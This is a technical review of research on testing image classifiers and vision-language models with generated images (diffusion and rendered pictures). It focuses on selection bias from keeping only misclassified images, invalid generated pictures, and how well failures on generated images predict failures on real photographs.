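Either the photographs didn't show what the caption described, or the failure is specific to the generated images. Both are plausible. A web search for an envelope with a red dot may well return ordinary envelopes, and nobody seems to have checked these downloads by hand. Wiles and colleagues also found that Imagen drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time for clear prompts and made more mistakes with longer descriptions. When asked for a salt shaker with a lemon slice on its side, it drew a lemon and no visible salt shaker. If a generated envelope doesn't look like an envelope, the image is invalid and the classifier could hardly label it correctly.

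These 12 pairs are the strongest evidence in the study against assuming that a failure on generated images will reappear on photographs. To decide between the two explanations, someone would have to compare the photographs with the generated images and discard any that don't match their captions.

### Failures that the search doesn't reach

The checks so far start with a failure on generated images and test whether it recurs on photographs of the same thing. They can show that the failure is spurious, but not how many failures on real photographs the generated images miss.

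For the Persian cat, the automatic search ended with a green background and missed snow, where the failure rate was about twelve times higher and the classifier answered "snow leopard" five times as often. The search can only describe what appears in images generated from the base prompt, and Imagen rarely puts a Persian cat in snow unless prompted to. A person who saw the label "snow leopard" would probably have thought of snow quickly, so it makes sense to combine the automatic search with a handwritten list of conditions.

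Imagen can also generate rare things too often. Wiles and colleagues found that 9 of 100 Imagen crayfish were blue, although only about one real crayfish in 10,000 is. A search that starts from these images will test blue crayfish far more often than they occur in reality, and may report failures that hardly any photographer would encounter. Conversely, ImageNet's training photographs include a lawnmower falling from the sky, which Imagen would almost never generate when prompted for a lawnmower. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that their method can prove that a failure exists but not that a classifier has none.

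### Using generated images to find real ones

In *DASH*, Augustin and colleagues (2025) use the generated image itself as the search query, which avoids the problem of matching words to photographs. They test vision-language models for object hallucination, which means reporting an object that isn't in the picture. They ask the model a yes-or-no question about whether an image contains a particular object, such as an animal or tool.

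The search works in several steps:

1. A diffusion model draws a picture, and a program repeatedly adjusts the inputs to the diffusion model so that the vision-language model becomes more likely to answer "yes". A separate object detector has to agree that the object isn't there. Because the program changes the inputs of the generator and not individual pixels, the picture continues to look more or less like a photograph.
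2. The finished picture becomes a query in ReLAION-5B, a cleaned version of the LAION-5B collection of web images. A version of CLIP turns every image into a list of numbers, and the search returns the images whose numbers are closest to the query's.
3. The program keeps the real images for which the vision-language model still answers "yes" and the detector still finds no object. It also removes near-duplicates, since up to 30% of LAION may be duplicated.
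4. Each real image that survives becomes a new query, which brings in more images like it, and the program filters those in the same way.
5. The program puts the results that came from the same image into one group and merges groups that look alike.

A group of similar real images that all produce the same false "yes" is better evidence of a systematic weakness than a single image, which might be a fluke. Augustin and colleagues tested three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, on 380 kinds of object and found more than 19,000 such groups, with 950,000 images in total. That total includes images found by a variant of the method that searches with written descriptions instead of generated images.

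So a generated picture that misleads a model can lead to real images that mislead it in the same way, but it is harder to say how reliably this happens. The *DASH* preprint does not report the share of generated pictures that led to at least one real failure. A failure on a generated image would be a good predictor if nearly all of them did, but a poor one if only one in fifty did. The large number of real images found is compatible with either, because ReLAION-5B contains billions of images and even a search based on a poor predictor has many chances to find a failure.

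A useful control would be to run the same search from generated pictures that don't mislead the model. The model will also make some mistakes on the photographs found this way, and only the mistakes beyond that number are due to the misleading pictures. The written-description variant is a partial control because it searches without generated pictures, but it also looks for scenes likely to cause trouble, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

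The filter makes this method practical even if most leads fail, because the tester ends up with real images and doesn't need to trust the generated ones. But if the detector misses an object that is in the picture, a correct "yes" gets counted as a hallucination. *DASH*-B, a benchmark made from the results, has 2,682 images covering 70 objects, and half of the images contain the object asked about. Augustin and colleagues also trained PaliGemma further on the images that had misled it, and it then hallucinated less.

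Some of the images also misled vision-language models that had played no part in the search, which makes the images more useful as a benchmark. But by that stage the images are real, so this result shows failures transferring between models on the same real image. Similarly, many of the generated failures found by Wiles and colleagues also fooled a second classifier, which shows transfer between models on the same generated image. Neither result shows that a model which fails on a generated image will fail on a photograph.

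### Rebuilding the scene in a real room

The closest real match for an artificial image is a photograph of the same scene, with the same object in the same position. Such a photograph is nearly impossible to take for a diffusion image, because the object doesn't exist and nobody knows its exact shape or size. It is possible for computer graphics, which a program renders from a three-dimensional model. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) used this approach to check results from *3DB*, a tool for testing classifiers on rendered scenes, against real objects.

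They took a studio room for which they had a fairly accurate 3D model, and collected everyday objects that also had 3D models, some of which they scanned themselves. They rendered each object in the virtual room in many positions and orientations, and ran a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet on the renderings. For each object they chose five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. Then they put the real object in the real room, lined it up with each rendering using a phone app they had written, and photographed it.

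In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Since half of the chosen renderings were failures, its results on unrelated photographs would have matched 50% of the time, however hard the photographs were. With this even split, 85% agreement means that the classifier's failure rate on photographs was 70 percentage points higher for scenes it had failed on as renderings than for scenes it had got right. For example, it might have failed on 85% of the photographs in the first group and 15% in the second.

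This result is much stronger than the one from the photographs of flies and crayfish, and it concerns the hardest kind of prediction, whether the classifier gets a single image right. But the comparison covers only whether the answers were right, so the classifier may have given the rendering and the photograph different wrong labels.

Agreement was better for objects made of simple materials, such as a bowl, a mug and a sandal, than for metal ones like a hammer and a drill. Leclerc and colleagues think that modelling the surfaces more carefully might improve agreement further. Scanning doesn't capture how shiny a metal is and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour, so they had already adjusted the reflectance and roughness of the 3D models by hand, which isn't done for diffusion images.

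The classifier correctly labeled the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time and the rendered bowl 17.5%, even in an easy position on a white background, compared with 42% and 84% for ImageNet photographs of mugs and bowls. If these were the same 3D models as in the studio test, the high agreement there between renderings and photographs suggests that the classifier has trouble with that particular mug and bowl rather than with rendered images in general. The ImageNet comparison seems to give a different result only because its photographs show other mugs and bowls in other settings.

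The 85% is a result about pose, because Leclerc and colleagues varied the position and orientation of the objects, all in one room. Their other findings come from renderings, and nobody checked them on photographs. When they wrapped 3D objects in animal skins, the classifier lost 90 to 95% of its accuracy on pictures it had previously got right, and usually named the animal instead of the object. It also did better on a mug in front of an empty field or sky than on one indoors, where mugs usually are, probably because indoor scenes are more cluttered. Computer graphics gets pose right almost by definition, because the program sets the exact position of everything. A rendering or a diffusion image is most likely to differ from a photograph in its backgrounds and materials, which are also what testers mostly want generated images for.

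## What happens to the failure rate when only misclassified images are kept?

Leclerc and colleagues photographed equal numbers of renderings that their classifier got right and got wrong. Some makers of generated test sets instead generate a large pool of images, run one or more classifiers on it and throw away every image that the classifiers label correctly. This leaves a hard test, but the error rate on it doesn't measure how often classifiers fail under the conditions in the prompts, because the successes under those conditions have been removed.

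In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a test set by keeping only misclassified images, and reported that it lowered the accuracy of vision models by up to 60 percentage points. They also published one model's accuracy on the images before selection, so readers can see how much of that drop came from the selection.

### From 61,811 combinations to 4,835 images

Zhang and colleagues took 113 object categories that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet and paired each one with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from Broden, a collection of labelled images. This gave 61,811 combinations of object and condition. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the pictures from simple prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather". The correct answer for each picture is the object named in its prompt.

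Zhang and colleagues then ran four surrogate models on the pool and kept only the images that all four got wrong. A surrogate model stands in for the models that people will test later. Three of the four were versions of CLIP, and the fourth was an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. They had tried using between one and eight surrogates. As they required more surrogates to misclassify each image, three other models did worse on the images that remained, although the decline slowed after four surrogates.

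Graduate students and then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked the surviving images. The final set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material. CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the surrogates, labels a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks" and a plunger on a badminton court a tennis racket.

### The same model before and after the selection

Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 on the whole pool before selecting any images. The last row of the table is a result of their selection, because they kept only images that this model misclassified.

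| Images | CLIP ViT-L/14 accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.64% |
| ObjectNet photographs | 66.91% |
| Generated pool, varied backgrounds | 95.79% |
| Generated pool, varied textures | 94.02% |
| Generated pool, varied materials | 93.75% |
| ImageNet-D, after selection | 0% |

This model fails on about 4 to 6% of the generated images in the pool and on all of those in ImageNet-D, although both sets have the same generator, objects and conditions.

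The comparison with photographs is less secure. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the two photograph scores cover the same 113 categories. Their ResNet-50 scored 65.82% on ImageNet, while the one Wiles and colleagues used scored 76%, which suggests Zhang's team tested only ImageNet photographs from the shared categories. If the model chose from a shorter list of names for the generated images than for the photographs, that would explain part of the gap of about 20 points, because picking from 113 names is easier than picking from 1,000.

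The 60-point figure is for another network, ViT-B/16, which scored 72.14% on ImageNet photographs and 12.0% on ImageNet-D. The photographs differ from the generated images in source as well as condition, and only the generated images were filtered, so the difference is not purely the accuracy drop that Zhang and colleagues call it. Without the filter, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 19 to 21 points higher on generated images of objects in strange settings than on ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues also note that models do worse on ImageNet-D, which changes one thing per image, than on ObjectNet, which changes several. On the unfiltered generated images, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 27 to 29 points higher than it did on ObjectNet.

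We can't work out ViT-B/16's failure rate on the pool from its score on ImageNet-D. ImageNet-D contains only images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong, so it makes up at most about 6% of the pool. ViT-B/16 failed on 88% of the set, and those failures amount to at most about 5.5% of the pool. It surely failed on other images too, but the filter removed all of those that at least one surrogate got right. Its failure rate on the whole pool could be 5% or 40%.

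The filter can also change which condition looks worst. ViT-B/16 was right on 10.49% of the background images in ImageNet-D and 17.63% of the material images, so backgrounds seem harder. In the unfiltered pool, however, CLIP ViT-L/14 failed more often on materials than on backgrounds. The two models may differ in which condition is harder for them, but ImageNet-D scores can't show whether they do, because they cover only images that four models had already misclassified.

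### Photographs that went through the same filter

As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the same filter to ImageNet's own photographs, keeping those that the surrogate models misclassified. They then tested three other models on these photographs, including the vision-language models LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
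| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy fell about 57 points on the selected photographs, compared with 46 on ImageNet-D. Nobody had changed the background, texture or material in those photographs, so selection alone can produce a somewhat larger drop than the one reported for ImageNet-D.

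Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated images are about as good as natural ones at finding failures that transfer to new models. The table supports this for transfer between models on the same images, but as with *DASH*, that isn't transfer from generated images to photographs. The selected photographs show other objects in whatever settings ImageNet contains, and nobody compared a generated image of a plunger on a badminton court with a photograph of one.

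It is also unclear why the selected photographs were harder than the selected generated images. Failures on generated images may be more specific to the models used to select them. Or the selected photographs may include more flawed test items, such as photographs with wrong labels or several objects in view, which all four surrogates would misclassify however good they were. People checked the generated images, but Zhang and colleagues describe no such check for the photographs.

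A control closer to the main question would apply the same filter to matched photographs of the 113 objects in unusual settings. If the same pairs of object and background often survived the filter in both photographs and generated images, that would be evidence that the failures on generated images are real.

### Two options and a score near chance

LLaVA's accuracy of 49.65% on ImageNet-D is about what random guessing would achieve. Vision-language models reply in free text, which is hard to mark, so Zhang and colleagues had them choose between two options, the right category and one wrong one. LLaVA's score is not directly comparable with ViT-B/16's 12% because the two models were given different tasks.

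The two-option format also makes drops look smaller. If models answer correctly when they recognise the object and guess evenly otherwise, and if the photographs came with the same two-option question, then LLaVA recognised about 59% of the photographs and essentially none of the ImageNet-D images. Its published accuracy drop of 30 points therefore corresponds to a 59-point drop in recognition. For MiniGPT-4, the published drop of 17 points becomes about 34.

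LLaVA did worse than guessing between the two options on some images, choosing correctly on 40.53% of the texture images and 36.28% of the material images. This makes sense because Zhang and colleagues chose as the wrong option the incorrect category that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely, and on every image in ImageNet-D, CLIP ViT-L/14 had rated that category above the right one. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so the questions were built around the mistakes of one of its own parts. It is therefore a poor example of an unseen model, and MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder, is probably a fairer one.

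### Failures chosen with one network and tried on others

Wiles and colleagues built two datasets of misclassified images, and their results show how much the measured failure rate depends on which network selected the images. They started from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 web photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, and had the captioning model describe each one in at most two sentences. Imagen generated up to a thousand images from each caption. They kept images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, up to a limit for each caption, which gave 12,332 images. Selecting with a Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, gave a second set of 9,536. An image counted as a failure if the correct label was not among the network's top three predictions.

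A second ResNet-50, trained in the same way as the first except for its random starting point, failed on 78% of the images that the first had failed on. The first network failed on all of these images by definition, so roughly a fifth of its failures came from chance in its training run. Three networks that had first trained on a much larger collection of photographs failed on 39 to 53% of the same images. On the second dataset, a retrained copy failed on 77% of the images and the three other networks on 50 to 61%.

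A failure rate of 39% is still far above these networks' error rates on ImageNet, so many of the first network's failures reflect weaknesses that other networks share, at least on Imagen's pictures. Some may instead come from pictures that don't match their captions, which every network would be marked wrong on. None of these numbers is the rate at which a network fails on all the pictures Imagen generated for those captions. Calculating that rate requires the total number of pictures generated.

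Wiles and colleagues also calculated how consistently pairs of networks fail on the same images, on a scale where 0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement. On the two datasets combined, the selecting ResNet and the selecting Vision Transformer scored −15%, which would mean that they agree less than chance. The retrained copies of the two networks scored 28%. Since the copies had the same designs and training as the selecting networks, the negative score is almost certainly a product of the selection. Each selecting network fails on every image in its own dataset but on only some of the images in the other.

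They also tried to repair the failures by training Vision Transformers with 5% of each batch taken from the selected images. Top-choice accuracy on the held-out fifth of those images rose from 5.6% to 88.11%, while accuracy on ImageNet photographs went from 82.57% to 82.11%. The conditions may be too rare among ImageNet's photographs for the repair to show there. The network may also have learned how Imagen draws these scenes, since a plain random split would put pictures from the same caption in both the training and the test portions. Testing on photographs of the captioned scenes could distinguish these explanations.

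### How wrong pictures pile up among the failures

Keeping only misclassified images also keeps the generator's mistakes. A picture like Imagen's lemon without a salt shaker counts as a failure even if the classifier correctly answers "lemon".

Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 Imagen pictures, ten for each of 200 labels, and 3.95% of them didn't show the named object. The 1.45% error rate they reported counts only objects from the wrong WordNet family, so a test that requires the exact label should use the 3.95% rate. The porcupine was the only object that Imagen systematically got wrong.

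These are small numbers in a pool of images, but they are much larger among the failures. Suppose that a tester generates 10,000 images, that 1.45% show the wrong object, and that the classifier fails on 5% of the rest. There are 145 wrong pictures, and the classifier will "fail" on practically all of them. Of the 9,855 good pictures, it fails on about 493. The tester keeps 638 images, and 145 of them, or 23%, are invalid. The share depends heavily on how good the classifier is:

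| Failure rate on valid images | Invalid share of kept images, if 1.45% of the pool is invalid | Invalid share, if 3.95% is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 14% |
| 5% | 23% | 45% |
| 1% | 60% | 80% |

The more accurate the classifier, the larger the share of its apparent failures that are really the generator's mistakes. This matters for ImageNet-D because CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified only 4.21 to 6.25% of the pool. If 1.45% of that pool were invalid, invalid images would make up roughly a quarter to a third of its errors before anyone checked them. Stable Diffusion may well have made more mistakes than that, since the 1.45% comes from another generator and from prompts that named an object without an unusual setting.

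Requiring several surrogates to fail increases the share of invalid images among those kept. A valid image has to be misclassified by each surrogate separately, while an image of the wrong object makes them all fail together. If four models together fail on only 1% of the valid images, the last row of the table applies, and most of the kept images are invalid. Accuracy on new models fell as Zhang and colleagues added surrogates. This could be because the kept images were harder or because more of them showed the wrong object, and only the human check can distinguish the two explanations.

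### Scoring a condition by its middle picture

PromptAttack, a method by Metzen and colleagues, keeps correctly classified images as well as misclassified ones. It scores each condition by the median over its 16 images, so a few images showing the wrong object or condition don't determine the score.

Each picture's score is the probability that the classifier gives to "minivan", and the median of 16 scores is halfway between the eighth and the ninth. If seven pictures are useless and score near zero, the median still falls among the scores of the nine good ones. The average would drop a lot, and a filter that keeps only failures would keep all seven useless pictures and perhaps none of the good ones.

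The median fails when most of the pictures for a condition are bad. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that their method would then report an error that doesn't exist, and that a person has to look at the pictures to notice this reliably. They reduced the risk by giving the word "minivan" extra weight in the prompt, so the generator would be less likely to leave out the minivan. They tuned the weight because too much spoiled the images.

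The generated images lacked the conditions named in the prompt more often than they lacked a minivan. Of 30 images that a Vision Transformer classified as pickups, from a prompt asking for a minivan "in front of sunny people", many had no people. The generator usually rendered "lightning" as good lighting, and the images of minivans "from the rear" were a mix of rear and side views. The misclassifications may be real, but the prompts are partly wrong about what the images show.

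Metzen and colleagues checked whether the generator had drawn the wrong object by comparing two networks on the same pictures. On the prompt for a small orange minivan in a snowy forest, VGG16 (an older network) classified 25% of the pictures as snowplows, while ConvNeXt-B (a newer one) did so for only 1%. If the generator had drawn snowplows, both networks should have classified them that way. ImageNet-D keeps only images that every surrogate misclassifies, so it has no correct answer from a surrogate to show that the object is recognisable.

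They also generated many more pictures of the conditions they had picked out, up to 1,000 for one prompt, and counted errors on those. This is sounder than selecting individual images, as ImageNet-D does. A condition chosen from more than a thousand candidates based on 16 pictures will probably look worse than it is, because the search favours conditions whose pictures happened to produce many errors. Measuring the rate on a large new sample removes most of that bias. A new sample for ImageNet-D's prompts would consist mostly of images that the models get right.

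Metzen and colleagues also tested the networks on their 16 photographs of orange minivans in snow. Each network called between six and eight of them snowplows. ConvNeXt-B made the fewest errors, and ResNet-50 and VGG16 made the most.

| Network | Generated images called "snowplow" | Photographs called "snowplow" |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25% | 8 of 16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1% | 6 of 16 |

The failure clearly exists on photographs, and the generated images understated it. For ConvNeXt-B, the small sample can't explain the difference, since six errors in 16 are compatible with a true rate of about 15 to 65%. For VGG16, eight errors in 16 are only just compatible with a rate of 25%. A tester who relied on the generated images would have concluded that ConvNeXt-B was nearly free of this error. The photographs came from a search for the closest matches to the description, so they may show the orange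 paint and the snow more strongly than typical photographs. The size of the drop is unknown because there was no comparison set of ordinary minivan photographs.

### What people saw in the failing images

In software testing, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people to look at generated images that had made a classifier fail. Their paper, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, covers five test generators, none of which used a diffusion model. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's list, even if that label differs from the original. For example, a generator may start from a house number showing a 5 and alter it until the classifier labels it 1. If people also see a 1, the image is valid and the classifier is right, but the test has recorded an error. Riccio and Tonella therefore also counted how many valid images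 still showed the original object or digit.

On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed the expected digit. For the two worst generators, the figure was 9%. One of these, Sinvad, changes the compressed representation from which another network builds the picture, so its images looked like real house numbers, but more than nine in ten of the valid ones no longer showed the expected 5.

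Automatic checks didn't solve the problem. Riccio and Tonella tried two programs that flag images unlike the training data, and overall these agreed with people 78% of the time. But on pictures of pizza, made to test an ImageNet classifier, both programs accepted all 80 images. People rejected six of the 70 on which two assessors agreed, including four of Sinvad's ten. The programs' 87% agreement on this task came entirely from calling everything valid. (Filters based on CLIP recognise more, but they may share the errors of the models under test.)

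Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, repeated this kind of study with a diffusion model among the generators. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageNet's teddy bears and pizzas, and began with pictures that a VGG19 classifier got right. A search program then made 25 variants by adding noise to the numbers from which the model builds the picture. It kept the ones that left the classifier least sure of the right answer, combined and altered those, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds, stopping as soon as one variant got a wrong label. Two people then said what each resulting image showed, choosing between the expected class, eight classes that the classifier often gave, some other object, or nothing real. The program used a small or a larger first change to the numbers:

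| Class and size of change | Images that fooled the classifier | Valid | Valid and still showing the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear, small | 86 | 79 | 39 |
| Teddy bear, larger | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizza, small | 71 | 70 | 65 |
| Pizza, larger | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Nearly all of the images looked like real things, but only about half of the "failures" on teddy bears still showed a teddy bear, compared with around nine in ten for pizza. Perhaps a teddy bear turns into another soft toy, or into a live animal, more easily than a pizza turns into anything else. The search also favours ambiguous images much more strongly than a simple filter does, because it keeps moving towards them, and an image can become ambiguous to the classifier by changing into something else. So the teddy bear result probably overstates how many wrong images a filter on ordinary prompts would let through. The results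 still show that two classes from the same generator can differ greatly in how often their images match the prompt, and that a realistic image may not show what the prompt named.

The human check on ImageNet-D used easier questions. Zhang and colleagues showed each sampled image to ten workers, named the object, and asked whether they could recognise it in the image and whether the thing shown could be used as that object. A yes to either question was enough for the image to pass. They hid test items among the images, such as a ladle labelled "chair", and discarded the answers of anyone who got them wrong. The remaining 679 workers reached 91.09% agreement.

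If that figure means that about 9% of the images are doubtful, a perfect classifier would still score around 91% on ImageNet-D. Doubtful images then can't explain why ViT-B/16 scores 12%, and most of the failures on the final set are real errors on generated images. The figure may be somewhat generous, though, because the workers knew which object to look for. Someone asked to find a ladle will find it in a mixing bowl, but a classifier that answers "mixing bowl" has hardly made a serious mistake. The first-round annotators were supposed to remove images with more than one category, which should have caught the obvious cases. Asking people to choose from a list, as Maryam and colleagues did, would be a stricter test of the less obvious ones.

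A tester who keeps only the misclassified images can still estimate a failure rate by recording how many images were generated. Suppose a classifier fails on 5,000 of 100,000 generated images, and people check a random 200 of those failures and find that 150 show the intended object under the intended condition. Then about 3,750 of the failures are classifier errors, and the failure rate on the generated images is a little under 4%. That rate is the one to compare with the failure rate on photographs, and the selected images remain useful as a collection of hard cases. Checking 200 images takes an afternoon.

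## Are generated images easier or harder to recognise than photographs?

A tester who keeps every generated image, not only the failures, can compare the failure rate on them with the rate on photographs. Some researchers found that classifiers make far fewer mistakes on generated images, and others found the opposite. Much of this disagreement seems to depend on whether the scene was left to the generator.

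### Pictures from plain prompts

Wiles and colleagues found the largest difference in favour of generated images. The table compares how often their ResNet-50 failed on images Imagen generated from the base prompt and on ImageNet test photographs of the same animals.

| Label | Pictures generated | Failure rate, generated | Failure rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 9.1 million | 0.11% | 16% |
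| Fly | 1.4 million | 0.48% | 8% |
| Crayfish | 4.3 million | 0.93% | 18% |

The classifier failed on photographs about 17 times as often as on Imagen's pictures for flies, 19 times for crayfish and 145 times for Persian cats. The rates on photographs are rough because ImageNet's usual test set has only 50 photographs per category. The 8% for flies probably means four errors, which is consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 19%. Even 2% would be four times the rate on Imagen's pictures. Wiles and colleagues also counted closely related labels as correct for Imagen's pictures. If they marked the photographs more strictly, that would explain part of the difference, but probably not all.

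They suggest that Imagen draws "more canonical and conservative" pictures than photographers take. Consistent with this, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored about 20 points higher on ImageNet-D's unfiltered pool of generated images than on ImageNet photographs.

The small check with DALL-E 2 gave a less consistent result. The classifier got 29 of the 30 plain crayfish images right, counting lobsters and crabs as correct. If its true failure rate were the 18% measured on photographs, it would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. But it failed on 40% of the plain fly images, compared with 8% of fly photographs. Unless stricter marking explains that gap, whether a generated fly is easier or harder to recognise than a real one depends on which model generated it.

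### Pictures that people had posted online

Borji (2022), in *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?*, found that generated images were much harder for classifiers to recognise than photographs. Borji collected 1,862 pictures made by the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney from Twitter posts and Google searches, keeping only good-quality pictures that people could recognise. The pictures covered 17 categories, such as pizzas, elephants and tractors. The best of ten ImageNet classifiers got about 60% of them right, compared with 85.4% of ImageNet's photographs. With five guesses per picture, it scored about 80%, compared with 97.6% on the photographs.

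These pictures are probably not typical of a generator's output, because people tend to post striking images. Borji notes that the classifiers often failed on drawings, unusual objects and pictures with more than one prominent object. Photographs of similarly odd scenes might have been just as hard to recognise.

The classifiers did worst on kites, which they mistook for parachutes, balloons and umbrellas. These must have been toy kites, but the "kite" among ImageNet's 1,000 categories is a bird of prey, so the classifiers had no correct label for them. They did second worst on turtles, and Borji's scoring rule, which requires the predicted label to contain the category's name, would count "terrapin" as wrong for a turtle. Such problems explain only a little of the 25-point difference, though, since leaving out the kites would raise a 60% average over 17 categories to 64% at most.

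Borji also asked OFA, a model that answers questions about images, 241 yes-or-no questions about 50 generated pictures. It got 77.3% right, compared with 94.7% on a standard set of questions about photographs. Borji thinks the main reason is that the pictures show things that were not in the model's training data, such as an astronaut riding a horse. If so, the low score is due more to the unusual subjects than to the pictures being generated.

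Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with unusual content in *What's in Common?*. They showed 13 vision-language models pairs of pictures and asked which objects appeared in both. Of about 10,600 pairs, 45% were smartphone photographs, taken by four people, of up to seven objects on a simple background such as a blanket or a counter. The rest were computer renderings from Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, not diffusion images.

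The models generally did worse on the rendered pairs, though the difference was small for the models that did badly overall. The best models got only about 35% of all the pairs right. The renderings had stranger backgrounds, such as green marble and aluminium, and stranger proportions, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control, because the program resized objects to stop them overlapping. Ross and colleagues suggest that both the odd scenes and a general difference from the models' training images may have made the renderings harder, but their comparison can't separate the two effects.

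### The same scene, photographed and generated

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, generated images that matched, as closely as they could, the scenes in the photographs from two tests of object hallucination, POPE and AMBER. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, described each photograph, and a second model corrected the description using human annotations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated several candidate images. A program discarded candidates with missing or extra objects and kept the ones most similar to the photograph and its description.

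POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture. All five vision-language models did worse on the generated twins than on the photographs, by 0.6 to 8.1 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that generated images make these models hallucinate more, but their POPE figures suggest a different conclusion.

A model can get a POPE question wrong by missing an object that is there or by reporting one that isn't, and only the second mistake is a hallucination. Half of POPE's questions are about objects in the photograph. If a model has accuracy A and answers "yes" to a share Y of the questions, it correctly reports a share A + Y − 0.5 of the objects that are there and wrongly reports a share Y − A + 0.5 of those that aren't. The table gives these shares for the two most accurate models, in the version of POPE that picks the absent objects at random.

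| Model | Images | Present objects found | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Photographs | 91% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Generated twins | 80% | 11% |
| Qwen-VL | Photographs | 74% | 2% |
| Qwen-VL | Generated twins | 59% | 3% |

Both models reported absent objects about as often on the twins as on the photographs, and nearly all of their extra errors were missed objects. Results on the two harder versions of POPE were similar. The models may have missed objects that they would have recognised in a photograph. But some objects may have been absent from the twins or too badly drawn to recognise, in which case "no" was sometimes the right answer. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and only an automatic tool checked which objects it had drawn.

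AMBER gives stronger evidence of hallucination. All six models that Gao and colleagues tested mentioned more absent objects when they described the twins. The rate rose from 7.2 to 12.1% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 22.1 to 22.2% for mPLUG-Owl. This evidence has a similar weakness, because the list of correct objects came from the photograph. If the generator added a cup and the model mentioned it, the cup counted as a hallucination. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions about absent objects, the models ranged from 22.6 points worse on the twins to 4.9 points better.

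Nobody seems to have repeated this matched comparison with vision-language models and generators from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent result, from *TokenSwap* (2026), points the other way. The paper tests multimodal models on written questions in which a picture replaces one of the concepts. On 376 questions that had both a generated and a retrieved picture, the models' accuracy was 4.6% higher on average with the generated one. The paper's explanation is that generated pictures show the concept and little else, while retrieved ones often include distracting details. The two pictures had to show the same concept, but the rest of the scene could differ, so the generator could leave out such details.

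### Which scenes the generator draws

The failure rate on generated images can differ from the rate on photographs because the generator draws a different mix of scenes, or because the same scene is easier or harder to recognise when a generator draws it. To separate the two, sort the pictures of an object into types t, such as clear close-ups and half-hidden objects. Let p(t) be the share of photographs that belong to type t and f(t) the classifier's failure rate on them. Let q(t) and g(t) be the same quantities for generated images. The overall failure rates, G on generated images and P on photographs, then differ by

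G − P = Σ [q(t) − p(t)] · g(t) + Σ p(t) · [g(t) − f(t)]

The sum containing q(t) − p(t) is the effect of the mix, and the sum containing g(t) − f(t) is the effect of generating a scene instead of photographing it. These effects can have opposite signs, as in this invented example.

| Type of picture | Share of photographs | Failure rate, photographs | Share of generated images | Failure rate, generated images |
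|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear close-up | 60% | 2% | 95% | 4% |
| Cluttered or half hidden | 40% | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 13.2% | 100% | 5.6% |

Here the generated images are harder than photographs of the same type, but their overall failure rate is less than half that of photographs. The different mix of types lowers the rate by 10.9 points, and the way the images are drawn raises it by 3.2 points.

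Whether the researchers specified the scene could explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The pictures were easy to recognise when Wiles and colleagues named only the animal and left the scene to Imagen, but somewhat harder than the photographs when Gao and colleagues specified the scene. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is only plausible.

There is better evidence that generators produce easy scenes. For *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of 200 ImageNet categories with 13 freely available generators released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompt was just the category's name, the newer generators tended to show the object clearly, in the centre, against a plain or blurred background.

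They also used CLIP, as the *DASH* search does, to place similar images close together, then measured how well the generated images covered the range of real photographs. Density counts how many generated images fall near real ones, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby. Many of the generators had high density and low coverage, meaning they repeatedly drew a few typical scenes. Coverage rose substantially when the prompts were detailed descriptions of real photographs, so the narrow range comes partly from short prompts. However, anyone who already has such photographs has much less need for generated ones.

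A generator can also draw a rare type of object too often, as Imagen did with blue crayfish. Nine of 100 pictures showed blue crayfish, so the true share is probably about 4 to 16%, compared with about one in 10,000 in nature. Blue crayfish would raise the classifier's failure rate if they were hard to classify, but they can't have raised it much here, because the classifier failed on only 0.93% of all Imagen's crayfish. Even if all those errors were on blue crayfish, it still got about nine in ten of the blue ones right.

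A tester can correct for such distortions by measuring the failure rate for each type and weighting the types by how often they occur in photographs. The right weight for blue crayfish is probably well above one in 10,000, since people photograph them because they are rare. Weighting can't help with scenes that the generator never draws, because they have no measured failure rate.

### Traces that people don't notice

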